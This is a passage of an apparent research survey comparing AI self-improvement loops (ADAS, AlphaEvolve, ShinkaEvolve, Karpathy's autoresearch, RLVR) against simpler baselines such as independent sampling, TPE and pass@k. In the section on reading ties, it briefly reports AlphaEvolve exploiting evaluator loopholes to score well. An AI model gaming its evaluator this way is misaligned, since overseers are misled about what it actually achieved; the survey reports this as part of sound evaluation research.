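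El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether ADAS benefits from its own earlier designs. ADAS normally gives its meta agent every scaffold it has designed so far. One alternative gave the meta agent only the seven hand-written starting scaffolds, so each new design was an independent attempt. Another gave it the seven best scaffolds so far. The table shows the average test score over four benchmarks and three runs.

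| What the meta agent sees | Test score |
|---|---|
| No search (best starting scaffold) | 49.0 |
| All earlier designs (ADAS) | 52.2 |
| Only the starting scaffolds | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs | 55.2 |

ADAS scored 3.2 points higher than no search but 3.7 points lower than independent sampling. Selecting the best designs raised its score to 55.2, compared with 55.9 for sampling. That difference means little, because results on some benchmarks varied by several points between runs. An ablation that removed the whole search would have credited ADAS with the 3.2-point gain, even though its memory of earlier designs apparently made that gain smaller.

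### Where building on earlier programs helps

AlphaEvolve's ablations seem to contradict these results. Novikov and colleagues tested a version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time, and plotted its progress against the share of the computing budget used. It did clearly worse than the full system, both on kissing numbers and on finding faster ways to multiply matrices. Removing the problem-specific background from the prompts also worsened results on both tasks, which is further evidence for the value of designer input. Each result is an average over three runs.

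Lange and colleagues found something similar in ShinkaEvolve. On circle packing, repeatedly modifying the starting program gave the worst results. Always modifying the best program so far worked well at first but soon levelled off, and ShinkaEvolve's weighted choice of parents did best.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling also did worse than ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, and their nine problems did not include matrix multiplication. The versions without evolution are also at a disadvantage because they ask the model to edit a plain starting program, whereas Gideoni and colleagues' baseline asks for a complete new one. A model may find it hard to reach a very different solution in a single edit. Designers had also chosen the rest of the system to work with evolution. The ablations therefore show that AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve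 depend on evolution, but a separately designed sampler could still do as well. The ablations also don't cover the code that trains Gemini, so they don't show how much evolution contributed to AlphaEvolve's one clear case of self-improvement.

In a controlled study on problems from five domains, *DeltaEvolve* (2026) reports that hiding the scores from the model made little difference as long as the system still chose high-scoring programs to show it. Choosing the programs at random had a larger effect. This fits poorly with the success of sequential sampling, which also chooses at random. The results may differ because sequential sampling draws only from the latest generation, so the model sees fairly recent work, while the random version in *DeltaEvolve* draws from the entire history.

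Learning from earlier attempts matters more when the first attempt usually fails. Gideoni and colleagues gave several methods 24 hours for each of ten machine-learning competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, an agent designed for such competitions, in only two of them. Sequential sampling did so in six. Even independent sampling needed a step in which the model repaired its program until it ran, because first versions almost never worked.

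For these competitions, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) varied two parts of the agent separately. The search policy determines which earlier solution the agent continues from. The operators are the procedures for changing a solution, such as fixing an error or trying an improvement. The best combination raised the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. According to a summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026), more advanced search policies helped only marginally while the agent kept AIDE's operators. Designers write the operators, so here too a fixed human input limited what a better search could add.

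*FML-bench* (2026) suggests when a more complex search helps. On 18 machine-learning research tasks, an agent that always continued from its best solution performed nearly as well as the best tree-search agent. This simple approach tended to work when there were many ways to improve, and broader searches when there were few. An agent that started simply and switched to a broader search when progress stalled outperformed the other six agents.

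### What to match when matching budgets

Two methods can rank differently depending on whether they are given equal money, evaluations or time, so anyone who claims that a baseline had "the same budget" has to specify which resource was equal. Gideoni and colleagues matched money on the mathematical problems, the approximate number of evaluations on scaffolds, and hours on the machine-learning competitions.

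Matching the number of programs instead of dollars made little difference to the researchers' mathematical results. ShinkaEvolve's programs were slightly cheaper, partly because it sometimes used smaller models, so the baselines looked a little worse when the number of programs was matched. Matching time would have favoured the baselines, which took one to three hours per problem because many attempts could run at once, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours.

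The verdict can also reverse depending on whether budgets are matched by calls or by money. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation inequality with an expensive model and with a cheap one that cost about a fifteenth as much for input and a thirtieth as much for output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result but roughly a tenth of the money, so the expensive model wins only when calls are matched. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions, so the expensive model would win however the budgets were matched.

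It is sensible to give the search and random sampling equal amounts of whatever resource is scarcest for the person who will use the result. For scaffolds, that is usually the number of evaluations, since testing a scaffold typically costs $1 to $10 and writing one costs almost nothing. A company with a deadline may care more about hours. The cost of using the result can matter too. El and colleagues found that the scaffolds ADAS designed were more expensive to run than the hand-written ones. On two of the four benchmarks, the best automated designs became cheaper per correct answer only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two they never did.

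All these budgets leave out the designers' time. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but they got better at writing prompts with practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Two methods that each use $20 of model calls have not had equal resources if developers spent months on one method's prompts and an afternoon on the other's.

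### How to read a tie

When independent sampling ties with the loop, building on earlier results deserves less credit for the improvement. The sampler uses the same model, prompt, search space and evaluator as the loop, and it also proposes programs, tests them and keeps the best. A tie therefore doesn't show how to divide the remaining credit between the designers and the automated process of generating and testing programs, so it isn't evidence that the loop achieved nothing or that the designers achieved everything.

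The evaluator alone can take a lot of work to build. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that people have to design one that the model cannot exploit. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit several loopholes, such as an evaluator that checked a condition only at certain points instead of everywhere. A random sampler that uses the repaired evaluator therefore benefits from what the designers learned by watching the loop exploit such loopholes.

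Independent sampling has no loop between programs, but a sampled program can still run its own search. In the mathematical tests, each program could run for up to five minutes and use standard optimisation software, so it might try thousands of solutions and keep improving the best one.

A tie at a ceiling is also weak evidence of how methods compare on harder problems. All methods reached 0.3521 on the original uncertainty inequality, probably because nothing much better exists with three coefficients. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which tests another evolutionary system on circle packing, shows that a small increase in difficulty can separate methods that appear equal. With 26 circles, a naive baseline matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. With 32, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result.

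A larger experiment on mathematical proofs shows the same pattern. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternates between writing a proof and checking it with the program Lean solved the same nine problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. The basic agent receives error messages from Lean after each attempt, so it is a simple loop rather than an independent sampler. The result therefore suggests that more complex search adds little on most of these problems even at larger budgets, but not that feedback is unnecessary.

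The Decoder reports that the agents' success rates became similar on the easier problems, while the complete agent kept an advantage on the hardest. The researchers credit the basic agent's success partly to better language models and say the remaining advantage may shrink as models improve further. How much of a gain is due to an elaborate search may therefore depend on when the test is run as well as on the problem.

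## Testing autoresearch against classical optimizers

When researchers compare a loop with programs sampled from a language model, the baseline still includes the model. A classical optimizer tunes a list of settings by statistical rules, so it provides a baseline without a language model. Autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits the code for training a small model, is a good test case because many of its successful edits only change settings. One classical optimizer matched the best code-editing agent on this task, but people had first chosen which settings it would tune. In a later test on scientific tasks, tuning recovered at most half of an agent's gain.

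### Random search in neural architecture search

Researchers ran a similar test on neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, several years earlier. The search methods, based on reinforcement learning, evolution and gradients, all chose from a search space that people had designed. In the space used by DARTS, a gradient method, a network for images is a stack of copies of one small block. The search selects which operations, such as convolution or pooling, connect the parts of the block, while people decide which operations are available, how many blocks to stack and how to train the network.

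In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) kept the search space used by DARTS but replaced its search method with random search. They trained one large network that contained every candidate, updating a randomly drawn candidate at each step. They then scored random candidates with the shared weights and trained the best ones from scratch. On Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, random search found a language model with a perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS (lower is better). On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, random search had an average error of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS.

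Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2020) used an even weaker baseline in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each method with the average accuracy of networks drawn at random from its own search space. On CIFAR-10, no method beat that average by more than 1% in relative terms. Training tricks affected accuracy more than the choice of network did.

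Most of the credit for such accuracies therefore belongs to the people who designed the search spaces and wrote the training procedures. They had left so few bad networks in the spaces that searching could add little. As in the tests of program search, the baselines share this human input, so comparisons with them measure only the value of the search method.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch* in March 2026. Karpathy (2026) describes three files that matter. The first prepares the data and scores the model, and it stays fixed during a run. The agent edits the second, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. A person writes the third, which contains the agent's instructions.

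In each turn, the agent changes the training script, trains a model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the loss falls. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The loss is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The improver never changes, because the agent trains a much smaller model than the one it runs on.

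Karpathy's best-known result concerns nanochat, his project for training small chat models cheaply. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a private version of autoresearch cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight GPUs. The agent found the changes on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on the 24-layer model that set the record. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 useful changes.

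Less than a week before, people had made a larger gain by switching the training data to a dataset called ClimbMix and changing some settings, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success, and a contributor, ddudek, discovered that this one worked. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made the switch, because the data preparation is in the file it isn't allowed to edit.

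Some critics called autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated tuning that laboratories have used for years. Karpathy replied that older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", since his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), he called the criticism wrong and short-sighted, but said that without more specific instructions the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings that people normally choose before training, such as the learning rate. Another commenter, janalsncm, argued that a classical optimizer would have found most of the agent's changes much faster if someone had described them to it as parameters.

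The public record partly supports the critics. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a chart of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 improvements. Most of the labels describe new values for existing settings, such as half the batch size, a longer learning-rate cooldown, or a shorter attention window.

Karpathy's best counterexample comes from a later round, which lowered the training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The agent added new components to the network, including a "smear gate" and an extra skip connection, and some of them helped. But Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, another open-source project. The agent deserves credit for selecting, implementing and testing the components, and some of the credit for the ideas goes to modded-nanogpt and to Karpathy for pointing the agent to it.

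### Nine methods on one training script

In 2026, the researchers who built a hybrid optimizer called Centaur tested the critics' claim on autoresearch itself. They automatically extracted 14 settings from the training script and set the allowed range of each by hand. Each method had 24 GPU-hours of training per run, and the main comparison used three runs with different random seeds.

The nine methods were:

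- random search over the 14 settings
- three classical optimizers, called TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC
- two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model inside a classical optimizer
- an agent that could change only the 14 settings
- an agent that could rewrite the whole training script, as in autoresearch
- Centaur

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) sorts earlier trials into a good group and the rest. For any combination of settings x, it estimates the density of good trials, l(x), and the density of the rest, g(x). It then draws candidates and tries the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), which is the one most typical of the good trials relative to the rest.

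CMA-ES samples settings from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that worked. Centaur runs CMA-ES but shows a language model the state of the distribution and lets it override the proposed settings in 30% of trials. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61. The model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to an attention pattern that uses less memory. CMA-ES has no built-in information about GPUs or attention, so it would have to find such changes by trial and error.

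The starting script had a loss of about 0.991. The table shows the average final loss for some of the methods, and each method's reduction in loss as a share of the reduction achieved by the code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Final loss | Gain | Share of the Opus agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0037 | 26% |
| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0084 | 60% |
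| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0096 | 69% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0140 | 100% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0142 | 101% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9766 | 0.0144 | 103% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0171 | 122% |

The team concluded that editing code narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it. But for Opus 4.6, the gap to TPE is only 0.0002. That is smaller than the standard deviation between runs for the Gemini agent (0.0004) and the larger Qwen agent (0.0046), so the Opus agent and TPE are better described as tied.

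Language models did worse when they had to work within the 14 settings. With the smallest Qwen model, the agent limited to these settings ended at 0.9908, almost where it started. The two versions of LLAMBO, using the same model, lost about 60% of their trials to out-of-memory failures. The researchers also found that language models struggled to keep track of the search from one trial to the next, which TPE and CMA-ES do by design.

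### What a recovered gain means

The share of a loop's gain that a baseline recovers is

R = (L₀ − L_baseline) / (L₀ − L_loop)

where L₀ is the starting loss and the other terms are the final losses. For random search, R is 0.0037 / 0.0140, or about a quarter. The starting loss is a rounded figure, and a true value anywhere between 0.9905 and 0.9915 would put the share between 24% and 29%. For TPE, R is about 100% in any case.

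Random search, which does not learn from earlier trials, achieved about a quarter of the agent's gain. Anyone could therefore have obtained that much by trying enough values in the chosen ranges and keeping the best. The rest required a better search method. TPE matched the agent's gain without writing any code, so learning from earlier trials within the 14 settings was enough.

R depends as much on the loop as on the baseline. Random search recovers 44% of the Gemini agent's gain, and TPE recovers 169%. Someone who tested only Gemini would conclude that the agent was much worse than classical tuning, but if they had tested only Opus, they would conclude that the two were about equal.

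The recovered share also doesn't measure credit, because TPE and the agent may have reached the same loss through different changes, and combining those changes could then lower the loss further. Centaur's results show that a classical optimizer and a language model can complement each other, although its model adjusted settings and did not edit code. Even the version with the small Qwen model matched TPE. Replacing Qwen with Opus 4.6 added 0.0027, or 16% of the Opus version's total gain of 0.0171. That increase is a more useful measure of the stronger model's contribution than the total gain.

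Counting successful trials would instead make the language model look like the weaker partner in Centaur. In one run, it made 88 of the 275 proposals and accounted for 6 of the 24 improvements. That is about 7 improvements per 100 trials, compared with nearly 10 for CMA-ES. Yet Centaur did better than CMA-ES alone. The model's proposals may have helped partly by giving CMA-ES better places to search from. But when the model controlled 80% of the trials, the final loss rose to 0.9849 with the small Qwen model and 0.9902 with the larger one.

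### The search space as a hidden input

TPE could match the agent only after somebody had given it a search space. The researchers' program extracted the 14 settings automatically, but it could do so only because Karpathy had written the script with adjustable settings. The researchers then chose the ranges, and good ranges can greatly narrow the search before the optimizer starts.

Suppose that three settings matter and that good values fill a third of each range. A random trial gets all three right one time in 27, so 275 trials are almost certain to include a success. If the ranges were three times as wide, good values would fill a ninth of each range. Only one trial in 729 would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would fall to 31%. The optimizer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the person who set the ranges.

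The code-editing agent needed no such list, because it could change anything in the script and chose which changes were worth a training run. If a company already has a list of settings with sensible ranges, the benchmark suggests that the agent adds nothing beyond TPE on this task. If nobody would have written the list, TPE cannot run, and the agent gets credit for the whole 0.0140.

The agent also had designer input, since its prompt included a warning that large models would run out of memory and an instruction to prefer simple changes. The test was otherwise harder on the agent than normal use, because it had no tools and could not look anything up. Karpathy had named internet access as one of autoresearch's advantages over older methods, and his second round depended on outside ideas.

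The 24-hour budget covered only training, not the cost of running the language model, which is substantial for a model like Opus 4.6. TPE's own calculations cost almost nothing, so if the two methods tie on loss, TPE wins once these costs are counted. The budget also left out the researchers' work on the ranges, and that omission favours TPE.

### Newer models and longer runs

Several later experiments gave agents stronger models, longer runs or better search methods, but they compared agents with other agents or with people, so they don't show whether agents would still tie with TPE today.

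In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described two weeks of work by agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents tried to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial weights and some hyperparameters. The record fell from 2,990 steps, set by people, to 2,930. This 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, nearly 600 times the budget of one run in the Centaur team's benchmark. A classical optimizer with the same budget would have been an informative baseline, since much of the search space is numerical.

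*Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) compares four agents on autoresearch, each with 123 experiments and three seeds. A system that coordinates several models did better than any single model.

*Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports a much larger improvement on autoresearch. A plain loop lowered the loss from 1.0069 to 0.9767 and then stalled after about 255 runs, while a model-based search method reached 0.9342, a reduction 2.4 times as large. The Centaur team's benchmark started from a different loss, so these figures cannot be compared directly with TPE's 0.9768. But they suggest that the script still had room for improvement when TPE and the Opus agent tied.

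Another way to improve the loop is to test ideas more selectively. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) had the agent propose several changes, compare them and run only the most promising one. They tested this on nanochat with 30-minute training runs, 100 experiments per search and five seeds. The plain loop reduced the loss by 7.1%. Proposing several ideas and running the first gave 6.9%, choosing among them gave 8.4%, and choosing with access to the outcomes of similar past attempts gave 10.7%. The extra model calls for proposing and comparing ideas do not count towards the budget.

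Two details of these runs support the critics of autoresearch. The largest single improvement was a smaller batch size, which any classical optimizer could have found if batch size was among the settings it searched. The plain agent also kept retuning the kinds of settings that had already failed, much as the Centaur team had observed. Ji and Ding gave the judge relevant records of past trials, a kind of information TPE already has.

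Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the closest later comparison with classical tuning in *Automating ML for Science*. They gave agents published machine-learning models from several sciences and 12 hours on eight GPUs to improve them. On six benchmarks, they also ran Claude Opus 4.6 with the same budget but allowed it only to set up random search and TPE over the existing hyperparameters, not to change the network or the loss function. The table shows relative improvements over the published model, with the unrestricted figure averaged over four runs.

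| Benchmark | Tuning only | Unrestricted agent | Share recovered by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (classifying astronomical events) | 0.2% | 0.5% | about 40% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 2.7% | 6.1% | 44% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 3.5% | 7.5% | 47% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 1.4% | 11.6% | 12% |
| Mars-Bench (features of Mars) | 4.3% | 45.9% | 9% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 4.6% | 47.9% | 10% |

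Here the unrestricted agent clearly beat tuning on every benchmark except ATAT, where the gain was too small to divide reliably. The agent used the same Opus 4.6 that had tied with TPE on autoresearch, so a better model cannot explain the difference. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced the network that detects volcanic cones with a more suitable one. On PFDelta, it added a version of the evaluation metric to the training loss, but in only two of four runs. Tuning recovers 7% of the gain from the agent's best PFDelta run and 16% of the gain from its worst.

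Earlier human tuning probably explains part of the pattern. The original researchers had already run systematic hyperparameter searches for CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta, and further tuning recovered only about a tenth of the agent's gain. They had used fixed hyperparameters for DART-Eval and TIDMAD, where tuning recovered nearly half. Autoresearch may be closer to the untuned cases, because the best settings for its five-minute runs differ from those for a full training run. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but a classical baseline seems to recover more of a loop's gain when nobody has tuned the starting program for the task.

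## Testing reinforcement learning against repeated sampling

The coding and autoresearch agents described above don't change the weights of their own language model, but reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the form used for mathematics and programming, a model makes several attempts at a problem. A checker compares each answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The updated model makes the next round of attempts, so this is also a self-improvement loop. People supply the base model, the problems, the checker and the training algorithm.

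A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before it can learn from its successes. Sampling the base model many times is one way to find out how much of the gain was already within its ability.

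### How pass@k works

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a benchmark's problems. For k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts, however, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that putting the estimate into this formula gives results that are too low on average. The unbiased estimator for n attempts, c of them correct, is

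pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n, without picking any twice, are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, it is C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 56 / 120, so pass@3 is 53%. The simpler formula gives 49%.

A model can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and a base model solves each 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

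| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 | 47% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

Training has more than quadrupled accuracy in this example, but from the seventh attempt on, the base model is ahead.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They tested mathematics on six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to competitions, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They also tested programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about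 9 points at k = 128.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
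| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training produced no fundamentally new reasoning, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Their lists of solved problems fit this well. On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that test covered only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised the curve at every k.

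The narrowing is less uniform than the conclusion suggests. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, using the 150-step version of GRPO. The models trained with all six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and three of them did on the new Omni-MATH problems.

### Lucky guesses

A model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Another language model judged each attempt's reasoning several times.

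By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed its base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another competition set, because the base model soon produced correct solutions too, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. The judge had learned from the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning, so it may also be biased toward solutions written in that style.

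Lucky guesses can't explain all the crossings. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest school problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably account for part of the base model's lead on AIME and much less of it elsewhere.

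### New problems solved and old ones lost

A fall in pass@256 is a net result, so it can hide problems that the model has newly learned to solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time.

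The researchers attribute the losses to spending most of the training effort on problems that no longer need it. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of failing 256 times is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically zero. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of comparing it with others in its group, as GRPO does, so the model could still learn to avoid its usual mistakes. They then designed a method that gives most of the weight to these unsolved problems. The table shows its results on MATH-500, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

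| Attempts (k) | Base model | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

GRPO's curve falls below the base model's between four and eight attempts, while the new method's stays above it throughout. The narrowing therefore depends partly on how people design the training. On the 2025 AIME, the new method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or 3 more problems out of 30.

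Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved conditions under which training must narrow a model. Liu assumes that the set of solution strategies is fixed and that training changes only how often the language model uses each one. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any rise in pass@1 lowers the chance of solving some problem, because probability added to one strategy comes from another. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained model in pass@k when k is large. Pass@1 can rise without lowering the chance of solving any problem if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The theorem assumes that training never creates a new strategy, so it can't settle whether real training does, which is much of what the dispute is about.

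Several results suggest that longer training can help. Wen and colleagues report that an earlier project, ProRL, found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, though it also found some loss in pass@k. Its researchers suspected that other experiments had used too narrow a range of problems and stopped too soon. Longer training evidently has a different effect when the problems are repeated than when they are varied. The Omni-MATH experiment ran for 450 steps of 128 problems each, or nearly 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. Chen and colleagues saw the same decline when they went from 5 to 20 passes through their training set. On two benchmarks, average pass@1 barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

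Newer results from other kinds of task favour training. *KARL* (2026) reports that, for agents that search for information, the trained model's best of 2 attempts scored higher than the base model's best of 16. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, many base models needed more than 16 attempts to catch up. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested models with up to 256 attempts at writing formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The starting model could still catch up with more attempts, because the gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts. If it kept shrinking by the same amount with each doubling, it would close after about 5,000 attempts.

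By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop could be a single problem.

As of late 2026, the evidence supports a narrower version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. When a model is already good at mathematics, standard training on the subject mostly makes its existing solutions more frequent and can lose rare ones. Training can expand the set of problems a model solves within hundreds of attempts when the model starts out weaker at the task or the training concentrates on unsolved problems. Most of the experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The leading companies' models are far larger, and the results may be different for them.

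### What one trained attempt is worth

A gain in pass@1 is useful even if the base model could already solve the same problems, because most people who ask a question want one answer. The pass@k curves also measure this gain in base-model attempts, much as KataGo's compute multipliers measure the value of human ideas in compute. On MATH-500, the GRPO model scored 77.5% with one attempt and the base model scored 76.2% with two. A second attempt by the base model thus recovers 90% of the gain, as long as a checker picks out the right answer. In *KARL*, one attempt by the trained model matched eight by the base model. In *AuXSpec*, eight attempts by the trained model did better than 256 by the starting model, so each trained attempt was worth more than 32 of the starting model's.

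The number of base-model attempts that one trained attempt matches changes with k. On MATH-500, the GRPO model scores 93.0% with 256 attempts, which is equivalent to between 32 and 64 attempts by the base model (92.6% and 94.0%). One trained attempt therefore matches less than a quarter of a base attempt when someone can check 256 answers, though it matches two when someone needs a single answer. Credit for the training depends on how many attempts the user would otherwise have made.

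### Random rewards as a placebo

Repeated sampling shows what the base model could do without training, but not which part of the training produced the gain. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Spurious Rewards* by keeping the training procedure and changing the reward. The table shows how much each kind of reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from a starting score of 49.4%.

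| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding attempts by coin toss works like a placebo in a drug trial. The model still makes attempts, receives rewards and changes its weights, but the rewards contain no information about which attempts are correct. Training with these random rewards produced 74% of the gain from training with correct rewards, which added only 7.7 points more.

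Random and wrong-answer rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The substitutes for true marks also helped Qwen less on newer problems. On the 2025 AIME, which is more recent than the models' training data, they changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true marks did clearly better.

To explain the large effect on MATH-500, Shao and colleagues looked at how Qwen writes its solutions. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of them, although it had no way to run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code were right 28.0% of the time. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which would account for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain.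 Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training.

Random rewards can favour a model's existing habits because GRPO limits how far an update may change the probability of each token, or unit of text. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can fall to 72% and hit the lower limit, but it can't rise to 108%, so the upper limit never affects it. The limit therefore blocks some decreases for likely tokens but no increases. Over many random rewards, likely tokens become likelier, which strengthens the model's existing habits. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, scores rose or fell by chance. As expected, nothing changed when every attempt received a reward of zero.

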